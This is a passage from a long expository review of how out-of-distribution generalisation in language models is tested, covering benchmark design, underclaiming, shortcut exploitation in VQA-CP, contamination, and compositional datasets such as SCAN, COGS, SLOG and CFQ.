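Reporting each phenomenon separately helps somewhat, because readers can then apply their own weights. But a leaderboard needs a single score, and somebody has to choose the weights for it. A plain average over BLiMP's 67 sets gives more weight to the areas of grammar that have more sets. It also leaves out any phenomenon that nobody thought of.

Bowman and Dahl would keep crowd workers as the main source of items and have experts correct the results. Experts could add items where they see gaps, or intervene while the workers are writing. Bowman and Dahl cite OCNLI, a Chinese NLI data set whose makers paid bonuses for examples that avoided overused words.

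This might well have prevented the worst of SNLI's artefacts. It is less promising for rare constructions. By Linzen's figures, only 0.25% of subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have three or more attractors, or 25 in a representative test of 10,000. If one model got all 25 right and another got all 25 wrong, their overall scores would differ by a quarter of a percentage point. Detecting such small differences takes very large tests. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to notice an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% requires about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 items, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million. By contrast, a linguist with a template can produce a thousand sentences with three attractors in an afternoon.

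Adding the rare construction to both the training set and the test set would keep the test in-distribution, but the training examples would then teach the model the construction, as happened when BERT was trained on HANS-like pairs. That's fine for someone who needs a system that handles such sentences. But Linzen wanted to know what a model does without such training, which an in-distribution test can't measure.

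Bowman and Dahl explicitly set aside data efficiency and learning from few examples, so they don't answer Linzen's complaint about the size of pretraining corpora.

### The danger of underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) makes a different complaint, about how researchers report failures. He uses "underclaiming" for statements that make current systems sound less capable than they are. One of his examples comes from Linzen (2020), who wrote that current deep learning systems behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on examples from a new distribution, and cited a 2017 study by Jia and Liang as support. The systems in that study came before BERT, and later ones did much better on the same test. On one version of it, the best 2017 system had an F1 score of 39, compared with 64 for BERT and 69 for XLNet.

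The criticism is slightly unfair, because Linzen's sentence also cites HANS, which tested BERT. But BERT wasn't the best model of 2020 either. RoBERTa had been public for a year, and Bandel and colleagues later found that its large version could get most of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. Linzen's general claim about current systems went beyond his evidence, and on this test it was probably already wrong.

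Bowman shows that this was common in the field. He took a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The typical delay between a model's release and the analysis was almost three years. Models could improve a lot in that time. On one set of commonsense puzzles, BERT had scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Readers of the literature would therefore have compared the successes of the latest models with the failures of much older ones. The problem doesn't correct itself, because developers reproduce earlier successes with each new model but have little reason to repeat the tests that earlier models failed.

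He thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, including when they warn about bias. And if language technology may eventually have very large effects, some catastrophic, governments and researchers need an accurate picture of its abilities early enough to prepare.

As a remedy, he proposes that anyone describing a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was deliberately set up to trick that model or a similar one. By this rule, the small GPT-2 model's below-chance BLiMP scores in the 2026 study support reporting phenomena separately, but they are not evidence about the leading models of 2026.

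The last part of the rule reflects his view that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are meaningless. Any model that makes some errors can be given a test consisting only of those errors. Careful annotators also sometimes disagree with the majority label, so one could collect a test on which a competent person scores zero. In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman recommends the slower method of deciding which phenomena and domains would be informative, hiring careful workers to collect a representative sample of them, and checking every item. He adds that benchmarks no longer need large training sets, because pretrained models can manage without them. This is quite close to Linzen's test-only benchmark, though Bowman still prefers trained non-experts as the main authors.

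### When the new distribution becomes the target

Linzen wanted developers to compete on out-of-distribution scores. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened in a field where developers were already doing this. It presents the outcome as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

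In visual question answering, a model sees a picture and answers a question about it. Models had learned to guess from the question alone, since the answer to most questions beginning "Is there a ..." is "yes". To make such guessing fail, researchers built the VQA-CP data set. They grouped questions by their opening words and answers, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Answers that were common for a given opening in training were therefore rare in the test, and vice versa.

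This did make the training and test distributions differ, but in a very regular way, which most published methods exploited. Some directly used the categories of opening words that the test's makers had used to build the split. Many researchers also tuned their models on the test set, since VQA-CP had no separate set for tuning.

To show how much this mattered, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the picture. It looks up how often each answer followed the question's opening words in training, inverts those frequencies, and uses them as weights to pick an answer at random.

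| Method | Yes/no questions, new distribution | Number questions, new distribution | Yes/no questions, training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result in each column | 72.8% | 31.1% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary trained model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 79.5% |
| Random answers, frequencies inverted | 83.3% | 49.3% | 55.4% |

The random program beat every earlier method listed on yes/no and number questions. It got almost none of the remaining questions right, because those have too many possible answers. Its low score on the training distribution reveals the problem, but most researchers didn't test the same model on that distribution. They retrained on a more balanced data set first, which concealed the problem.

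Linzen's ban on fine-tuning on the benchmark wouldn't have prevented this, because the developers trained on the proper training set and exploited their knowledge of how the test differed from it. HANS is partly protected, because the shortcut works on half of its pairs, so a model that learned to do the opposite would score no better than guessing. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on both the old and the new distribution, and using several kinds and degrees of difference, so that no single trick works on all of them.

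### Models that nobody fine-tunes on the benchmark

PAID in its original form is now uncommon. Researchers mostly give a finished model the test questions directly, perhaps with a few worked examples in the prompt, so Linzen got the test-only benchmarks he asked for. But some of the preparation that used to happen in fine-tuning now happens earlier in training, where it is harder to see.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 pretrained models on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same multiple-choice questions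 and mathematics problems, and the difference disappeared. The older models gained more from this fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

This need not involve seeing the test items. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage in the original format, but gained one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the items as multiple-choice questions. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice in general. Developers can also prepare a model by selecting its pretraining text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples, so this selection brings the training text closer to the test without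 making the two identically distributed in Linzen's sense.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did what Linzen advised against. They fine-tuned 61 models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, so that all the models had the same final preparation. The average agreement between benchmarks about the order of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Two benchmarks now put a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

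Zhang and colleagues' method makes the comparison fairer, but it also restores the stages of PAID that let models learn a data set's quirks. We still can't infer which rules the models follow from a stable ranking on in-distribution tests, as the experiment with 100 copies of BERT showed. Zhang and colleagues address a different question, since they offer their method as a measure of what a model can achieve after adaptation.

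The method also needs a suitable training set, and many benchmarks have none. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which data were used to prepare it. Wang and Heckel instead train the model on the test questions themselves. After one worked example, the model answers each question several times and learns to prefer whichever answer it gives most often. This seems to work for mathematics, but it could backfire on a test like HANS, because a model that consistently follows a shortcut would learn to follow it even more consistently.

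Linzen's complaint about pretraining size remains just as valid, because general leaderboards still rank models that have seen very different amounts of text. The main exception is the BabyLM Challenge, a competition using small fixed corpora, described in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). One objection to his proposal, about experts, has become more serious because when a benchmark has no training set, its author alone decides what counts as the task. Goodhart's law also still applies if developers choose pretraining data with particular benchmarks in mind. The delay that Bowman described is still visible, since Zhang and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion weights.

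Bowman and Dahl's advice about reliable labels and adequate size holds for any test. Their plan to keep tests in-distribution works less well now, because it assumes that whoever designs the test also controls the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that this was once normal. It examined 30 language models and found that the developers of 23 had published scores on public tests without adequately reporting how much of the test material was in the training data.

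## How is an out-of-distribution test of language built?

Researchers can be sure that a test lies outside the training distribution if they create the training data themselves. Usually they write a small grammar, have a program generate sentences from it, and choose which ones the model trains on. The drawback is that the sentences are artificial.

### New combinations of familiar words

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) observed that a person who learns a new verb, "dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". To test whether networks can do this, they built SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands paired with the actions that carry them out. For example, the answer to "jump left" is LTURN JUMP. The commands use only 13 different words, and the answers use six actions.

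When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random and trained on 80% of them, their best network got 99.8% of the rest right. One network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands.

The training set contained "jump" only on its own, along with every command with the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The test consisted of all the longer commands with "jump". The best network got 1.2% of them right.

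The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave a score of 90%. The two tests look equivalent but gave opposite results, probably because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen how it combines with other actions. JUMP appeared in only one training answer. The network that did well on "turn left" still made strange mistakes, such as failing on "jump right and turn left" when it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice".

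One objection is that nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni tried to answer this by adding longer "jump" commands to the training set. With eight, the score on the remaining commands rose to 38%, and with 32, to 88%. The network could learn the pattern, but it needed many more examples than a person would. Loula and colleagues ran a follow-up, described in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), that withheld only new arrangements of words the network knew well from other combinations, such as "jump around right". They still concluded that networks don't learn compositionally. Others doubted that SCAN was the right test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), for example, argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation.

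### COGS and the hedgehog

SCAN covers very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, applied the same idea to ordinary sentences, which a model has to translate into a formal statement of their meaning. For "A cat smiled", the right answer is

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

This means that x₁ is a cat, x₂ is an event of smiling, and the cat is the one who smiles. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero.

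A probabilistic grammar generates the sentences. Its rules set what a phrase can consist of (for example, a sentence can be a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase) and how often to use each option. The vocabulary has 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. Although the grammar is small, its sentence types make up 70–80% of sentences in ordinary English, according to an earlier count in five corpora.

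Kim and Linzen generated 30,000 sentences and used 24,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for an in-distribution test. They added to the training set the meanings of 140 single words and 15 special sentences, which they call exposure examples. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, where it is the subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". The generalisation set has 1,000 sentences in which it is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other nouns appear as both subjects and objects across thousands of training sentences. Kim and Linzen chose a single example because people need very few. They cite a study in which children just under three used a made-up verb in the passive after hearing it only in active sentences.

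There are 21 such cases, each with 1,000 test sentences. In 18, which Kim and Linzen call *lexical*, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but the two never appeared together in training. In the other three, called *structural*, the structure of the sentence is new. Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and two versions of an older type of network, the LSTM. The table gives some results for the Transformer and the better LSTM.

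| Case | Example in training | Example in the test | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to object | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog | 31% | 18% |
| Object to subject | Henry liked a cockroach | The cockroach ate the bat | 87% | 51% |
| Single word to subject | shark | A shark examined the child | 17% | 3% |
| Active to passive | The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed | 99% | 48% |
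| Modified object to modified subject (structural) | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned | 0% | 0% |
| More clauses inside clauses (structural) | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced | 0% | 0% |

All three networks scored between 96% and 99% on the in-distribution test. On the whole generalisation set, the Transformer averaged 35% and the two LSTMs averaged 32% and 16%, with a standard deviation of six to eight points across runs of the same network.

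An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly. This makes scoring easy but treats very different mistakes alike. The LSTMs often produced a formula with the right structure and one wrong word, such as "inflate" for "bless". About 12% of the Transformer's errors were formulas that didn't end properly, often because the last bracket was missing. Later revisions of COGS showed that the notation itself caused part of the difficulty. The first results had already suggested this, since the Transformer scored 87% on moving common nouns like "cockroach" from object to subject position but only 45% on names like "Charlie", although names have the simpler formula.

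The results also depend heavily on the use of a single exposure example. When Kim and Linzen repeated the experiment with 100 examples for each such word, the Transformer's overall score rose from 35% to 63%, and its score on "hedgehog" as an object rose from 31% to 86%. So the original failure was largely due to how rare the word was. The structural cases don't depend on particular words and received no extra examples, so this experiment didn't test whether more data would improve performance on them.

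Children do occasionally hear some of the withheld structures. In a corpus of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found over 100 objects with a modifier like "on the plate", and 13 subjects with one. They acknowledge that nobody had tested whether people would extend such modifiers to subjects without ever hearing an example. COGS also contains only cases where extending the pattern gives the right answer, which isn't always true in real English. We can say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book". A learner that extended every pattern it met would therefore do well on COGS but make mistakes in English.

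The guarantee about "hedgehog" also applies only to models trained from scratch on COGS, since a pretrained model has probably read about hedgehogs before.

### More structural cases

Because 18 of the 21 COGS cases are lexical, a model can get every structural sentence wrong and still score 86%. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) therefore added 17 structural cases, including questions and relative clauses in new positions. Existing models were close to perfect on COGS by then, but the best Transformer tested on SLOG scored 40.6%, even though some of the models were pretrained. A parser that builds an explicit structure for each sentence scored 70.8%.

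The best parser in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reached 90.7%. It uses a pretrained network to assign each word a grammatical type and then combines the types with hand-written rules, so its score is not evidence that a plain language model would generalise this way. The Transformers' scores date from 2023, so they are poor evidence about the leading models of 2026.

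The score on a single SLOG case can hide large differences between structures. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, tested a small network that learns its own rules for combining words on top of BERT. It scored 41.4% on 1,000 questions that contain a modified noun phrase. When Wei sorted these by structure, the network had got all 414 questions about the subject right, such as "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", and all 586 questions about the object of an active verb wrong. Linzen's advice to report each phenomenon separately therefore depends on dividing the phenomena finely enough.

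### Measuring how different two sets are

SCAN and COGS withhold hand-picked examples from training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues wanted a method that would choose the split automatically and measure how different the training and test sets are.

A sentence has *atoms*, its basic building blocks, and *compounds*, the ways in which those blocks combine. Suppose a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test then asks "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets of questions use the same atoms, but the test questions combine verb and question form in new ways. In a real data set, the atoms are the rules of the program that generated the sentences, and the compounds are combinations of these rules.

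To compare two sets, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient. If item k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set, then

C = Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

divergence = 1 − C

The coefficient is 1 when the two sets have identical shares and 0 when they have no item in common. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the exact shares matter. Keysers and colleagues set it to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the two sets equally. They set it to 0.1 for compounds because they considered whether a compound occurs in training more important than how often it occurs.

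A simplified version of the example shows the effect of α. There are two question forms ("who" and "did") and two verbs ("direct" and "produce"), and we ignore the names. Half of the test questions combine "who" with "produce" and half combine "did" with "direct". In the training set, these two combinations together make up a share s, divided equally between them, and the other two combinations divide up the rest equally. Each tested combination then has a share of s/2 in training and 1/2 in the test, so

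C = 2 × (s/2)^α × (1/2)^(1−α) = s^α

| Share of training questions with the tested combinations (s) | Atom divergence | Compound divergence (α = 0.1) | Compound divergence if α were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The atom divergence is zero in every row because each verb makes up half of the verbs, and each question form half of the question forms, in both the training and test sets. With α at 0.1, the compound divergence drops steeply as soon as a few examples of the tested combinations appear in training. With α at 0.5, it would still be 0.90 if 1% of the training questions contained these combinations.

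Keeping the atoms alike in training and test ensures that a low score comes from the new combinations and not from unfamiliar words. COGS lacks this control. "Hedgehog" occurs once in over 24,000 training examples but in 1,000 test sentences, so the test combines a new combination with a word that is very rare in training.

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. They generated the questions from 443 rules. The model has to turn each question into a database query. To build a split, a program starts with two empty sets and adds one question at a time, choosing whichever keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. The splits they recommend have the highest compound divergence the program could reach, about 0.7, and an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

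Three types of network scored 97–99% on a random split of CFQ but 15–19% on the high-divergence splits. When the researchers rebuilt SCAN in the same way, scores fell from almost 100% to 1–6%. On CFQ, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length explained only 11–22%.

Compound divergence requires a record of the rules used to produce each sentence, which is available for generated sentences but hard to get for natural text. Kim and Linzen also object that the resulting split may not correspond to any linguistic distinction. A score of 17% shows that a network handles new combinations badly, but not which constructions it has failed to learn. COGS uses a hand-made split, in which each withheld combination has a name and never occurs in training. Compound divergence is better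 for comparing how hard two tests are, while a hand-made split is better for finding out what went wrong.

Keysers and colleagues also advise using a random split to choose settings such as network size. If developers tune on data that differ from the training set in the same way as the test set does, information about the test influences their choice of settings, as happened with VQA-CP.

### Training data that fits two rules

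In COGS, a learner that breaks sentences down as English speakers do has only one sensible answer. By contrast, the agreement experiment with the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule deliberately left the answer open. McCoy and colleagues used the same design for English questions in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*

We turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front, which gives "Does the zebra chuckle?" A learner who has heard only simple questions could conclude that the rule is to move the *first* auxiliary or the auxiliary of the *main* clause. The two rules give different results for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

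Noam Chomsky used this example to argue that people must have an innate bias towards rules based on the structure of a sentence rather than the order of its words. He claimed that children rarely hear questions that would decide between the two rules, yet all of them learn the right one. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are, and some researchers have since trained models on speech to children to find out what they can learn from it.

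McCoy and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar with 75 words. Each input ended with a marker indicating whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. Sentences with a relative clause on the subject, like the one about the zebras, appeared in training only as sentences to copy, never as questions. Sentences with a relative clause on the object did appear as questions, such as "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?". These questions rule out a third possibility, moving the *last* auxiliary, which would give the same answers as the main-auxiliary rule on the zebra sentences.

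The test score counts only the first word of the question. Most networks almost never got a whole question of this type right, because they cut it short or confused similar words, but the first word is enough to identify the rule. The test leaves out sentences whose two auxiliaries are the same. It also leaves out those with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a network could pick the right one by matching it to the subject. Most networks began over 98% of their questions with one of the two auxiliaries, so a low score means that a network followed the first-auxiliary rule rather than making some other error.

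The results depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. The standard LSTMs had a median score of at most 5%, so their answers mostly followed the first-auxiliary rule. The GRU, a similar type of network, scored 78% with one kind of attention mechanism and 17% with another. Scores for one architecture ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so a single run would have shown very little, as with the hundred copies of BERT.

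A preference for the main auxiliary also doesn't prove that a network has a general bias towards sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues checked this by training the same architectures on the agreement task. Two ordinary networks that had preferred the main auxiliary now almost always followed the nearest noun. Only one network chose the structural rule in both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. The researchers had designed it around grammatical trees and gave it the correct tree for each sentence.

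Keeping the training data ambiguous is difficult. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained one GRU on both tasks at once and left only the agreement task ambiguous. When the sentences in both tasks had auxiliaries, the network's score for agreeing with the subject rose from 4% to 99%. The researchers suspect that the network hadn't transferred anything about structure from one task to the other. The question data happened to include sentences like "my zebras by the yak do read", which show directly that the verb agrees with the subject.

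Later studies found that pretraining and the length of training matter too. Mueller and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretraining biases such networks towards structural rules. In 2023, Murty and colleagues found that small Transformers trained from scratch could start to follow the structural rule long after their in-distribution accuracy had stopped improving. Developers often stop training when the score on held-out data levels off, and in such a case they would record the wrong preference. Kim and Linzen stopped training their COGS models this way, so longer training might have raised some of the models' scores.

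### Longer and more deeply nested sentences

A grammar that lets a clause contain another clause can produce sentences of any length, so training data always has a longest sentence, and a test can use longer ones. In one SCAN experiment, the training set contained all 16,990 commands that require up to 22 actions, and the test set contained the other 3,920, which require between 24 and 48. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right.

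To test whether the network failed because it stopped too early, Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions. Its score rose to 60.2%, so early stopping was a large part of the problem. It was not the whole problem, because the network still got only 23% of the 48-action commands right, compared with about 96% of the 24-action ones.

In COGS, training sentences have at most two levels of nesting and test sentences have between three and twelve. The networks failed almost completely, even on sentences with three to five levels. In about 90% of their errors, the answer ended too soon.

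Deeper sentences are also longer, so it is hard to tell why models fail on them. Kim and Linzen looked at sentences in the *in-distribution* test whose answers were unusually long. The LSTM got 68% of these right, but only 2% of the sentences with more deeply nested phrases like "in the bottle on the table", so depth clearly added to the difficulty. The Transformer got only 13% of the long in-distribution answers right, so length alone could explain most of its failure. Long sentences also require position numbers that never occurred in a training answer, but this mattered less, since wrong numbers were the only mistake in 0.5% of the errors.

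Pretrained models also scored lower on deeper nesting. On SLOG, T5 scored 93% on sentences with phrases nested three deep and 17% when they were nested five to twelve deep. Meta's LLaMA scored 99% and 21%.

Kim and Linzen count a model's failure at twelve levels as a flaw, although they cite evidence that people can understand three to five levels and that more than five rarely occur in text. They do so because the rules of English determine what the sentence means and the model doesn't have a person's memory limits. This is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model has learned the rule. The failure is less convincing as evidence that the model differs from people, who would also fail at that depth.

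### Does the training data determine the answer?

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that we learn nothing about a model from a failed test if no learner could have worked out the answer from the training data. They propose a formal condition for a fair test.

Under one definition, a test is fair if a simple learner that already knows how each sentence divides into parts would get everything right. During training, this learner sees the right value of every part and of the whole sentence, and it records these values in a table. For each operation, such as "not", the table lists the output for every input seen so far. To get everything right, the learner needs training data that show each operation applied to every input it will have in the test.

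The example uses short logical formulas. The arrow means "if ... then", which is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. "Not" reverses a truth value, and an operator this report calls "same" leaves it unchanged.

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| true → same false | true → not true |
| true → not false | true → same true |
| false → not true | false → not false |
| false → same true | false → same false |

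Four of the eight formulas are enough to determine how "not", "same" and the arrow work. In the training column, "not" and "same" each occur with both true and false, and the arrow occurs with all four pairs of values. To work out "true → not true", the learner looks up "not true", which is false, and then the arrow with true on the left and false on the right. If we removed "true → not false" from the training set, it would contain no example of "not" applied to false, and the test formula "false → not false" would no longer be fair.

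Geiger and colleagues built a much larger fair test from artificial NLI pairs with words like "every", "some", "no" and "not", and trained networks on 500,000 examples. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing would give 33%, even though one of them had learned the training examples almost perfectly. Two networks designed for the task, which compare the premise and the hypothesis part by part, scored 80% and 90%. Since the training data were sufficient, the researchers attributed the standard networks' low scores to their architecture.

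But the condition only guarantees that the data are sufficient for a learner that can already divide up the sentences. A standard network has to learn how to divide them, and in that sense the test still favours networks with the right structure built in.

The condition is also very strict. By this standard the "jump" test in SCAN is unfair, because the training data contain no example of "twice" applied to jumping, so the learner's table would have no entry for it. Lake and Baroni consider the same data sufficient, because a learner could learn the rule "do x twice means do x, then do x again" and apply it to any x. People seem to learn such rules. Whether the test is fair therefore depends on how much we think a competent learner should assume without being shown.

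The question-formation experiment is unfair by any standard, since both rules fit the training data. This doesn't matter for finding out which rule a network prefers, but it means the result can't prove that a network is unable to learn the main-auxiliary rule. When McCoy and colleagues added questions that distinguish the two rules to the training data, even the ordinary network they tested learned the main-auxiliary rule perfectly, judging by the first word of its output.

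### Training on a few test items

Most tests have no proof of fairness, but after a model fails one, researchers can check whether the data caused the failure. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) take a model that has failed a difficult test, train it briefly on a few examples of the same type, and retest it on both the difficult test and the original one.

If the model now does well on both the original test and the difficult one, its original training data probably lacked variety. If its scores don't change, the model probably has a weakness that a few examples can't fix. If its score on the original test falls, the two data sets conflict, and the difficult test may have artefacts of its own.

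They tried this with models from before BERT on five altered versions of MultiNLI, and on Jia and Liang's reading test.

| What makes the test difficult | Gap between the two tests after more training | Score on the original test |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Almost closes | Holds |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Almost closes | Holds |
| A misspelt word | Remains | Holds |
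| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Remains | Holds |
| Reasoning about quantities | Closes | Falls |
| A misleading sentence added to the passage | Closes by about 60% | Falls |

For the first two tests, one of the models closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set. The models had failed these tests because they had never seen such odd phrases, not because they couldn't cope with overlapping words or negation. The misspelt words were a more lasting problem, even for a version of the model that also read words letter by letter.

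The result for quantities looks suspiciously good, since a model seems unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly answer over 80% of this test. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". The models had evidently learned such shortcuts, which lowered their scores on the original test. In the reading test, they had probably learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage, where the misleading sentence always appeared.

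Even when the gap closes and the original score does not fall, the model may have learned only a pattern specific to the test, as BERT might have done with the HANS-like pairs. The method also fails when nearly all the test items have the same label, because the model can learn to give that label every time.

Liu and colleagues attribute a gap that closes with extra training to a fault in the data rather than the model. That is right if we want to know what the model can learn. But a person reading "and true is true" for the first time would see without practice that it adds nothing, so a model that needs even 100 examples still differs from people in its inductive bias.

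## What is the training distribution of a pretrained model?

The training distribution is clear for a network trained from scratch on COGS, because Kim and Linzen generated every training sentence. They knew that the network would see "hedgehog" once, as a subject, so any sentence with "hedgehog" as an object had to lie outside the training distribution. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) apply the usual definition to inputs and answers together, so a test is in distribution only if every combination of input and right answer is as probable in the test as in training.

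T5 had processed about a trillion tokens of web text before anyone fine-tuned it on COGS. The definition still applies, but nobody can determine how probable the sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog" was under the process that produced those tokens.

### Several training distributions

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers. They treat pretraining data, training (or fine-tuning) data and test data as coming from three distributions that may all differ, and classify each experiment by which of these distributions differ. The experiments described earlier fit roughly into their five categories as follows.

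| Where the shift lies | Example |
|---|---|
| Between training and test, with no pretraining | A network trained from scratch on COGS and tested on its generalisation set |
| Between fine-tuning and test | BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI and tested on HANS |
| Between pretraining and fine-tuning | BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI and tested on held-out MultiNLI pairs |
| Between pretraining and test | GPT-2 tested directly on BLiMP's minimal pairs |
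| In several places at once | BERT and RoBERTa, with their different pretraining, both fine-tuned on MultiNLI and compared on HANS |

Calling HANS "out of distribution for BERT" is therefore incomplete. HANS is out of distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, which contain very few pairs of the kind it tests, but BERT's pretraining text must have contained plenty of sentences like "The lawyer visited the doctors".

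Recent models have more stages than this. Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data, was pretrained, then fine-tuned on worked examples, then trained on preferences between answers, and finally trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected this, but it shows that checking only the pretraining corpus is not enough.

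For many models, outsiders can't check any of the stages because the data are secret. Hupkes and colleagues use the term *assumed shift* for experiments in which researchers claim to test generalisation without examining how the test relates to the training data. Some researchers have no access to the data, some have access but don't analyse them, and others rely on general linguistic knowledge that a construction is rare. Most of these experiments tested pretrained models directly. Their share rose in the five years before the review, and Hupkes and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing size and secrecy of training corpora.

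Breadth causes a different problem, which publishing the data wouldn't solve. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes pretraining text as a mixture of sources:

P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M

Each P is one source, such as news or programming forums, and each α is its share of the mixture. A test made up entirely of text from source j is out of distribution by the textbook definition, because the corpus has many sources, even though every test item could have been drawn from the pretraining mixture.

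Such a test can still be hard. No input is more than 1/α_j times as likely in the test as in pretraining, so the earlier bound on error applies with k = 1/α_j, provided that each input has the same right answer everywhere. If the source makes up 0.1% of the corpus, k is 1,000, and a model with an average error of 0.1% in pretraining could still fail every test item. A corpus that contains a little of everything covers almost any test in this weak sense.

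The right answer for the same input can also differ between sources. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. This is normal in word prediction, because the likely next word depends on the kind of text. Changing the mix of sources therefore changes both the inputs and the right answers.

### T5 and the hedgehog

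In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) fine-tuned T5-base, which has about 220 million weights, on COGS. It got 83.3% of the generalisation set right, while the same network without pretraining got 32.3%. Pretraining seemed to have taught T5 to put familiar words into new combinations.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, objected that the combinations were probably not new to T5. Its pretraining corpus, a large collection of English web pages called C4, almost certainly contains "hedgehog" as a grammatical object, and contains the word far more than once.

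They compare this to Jean Berko's 1958 experiment, in which she showed children a picture of an invented creature called a "wug", then a picture of two of them, and asked what they were. A child who answered "wugs" must have applied a rule, because the child had never heard that word. If Berko had used a slug, the child could have remembered "slugs" instead.

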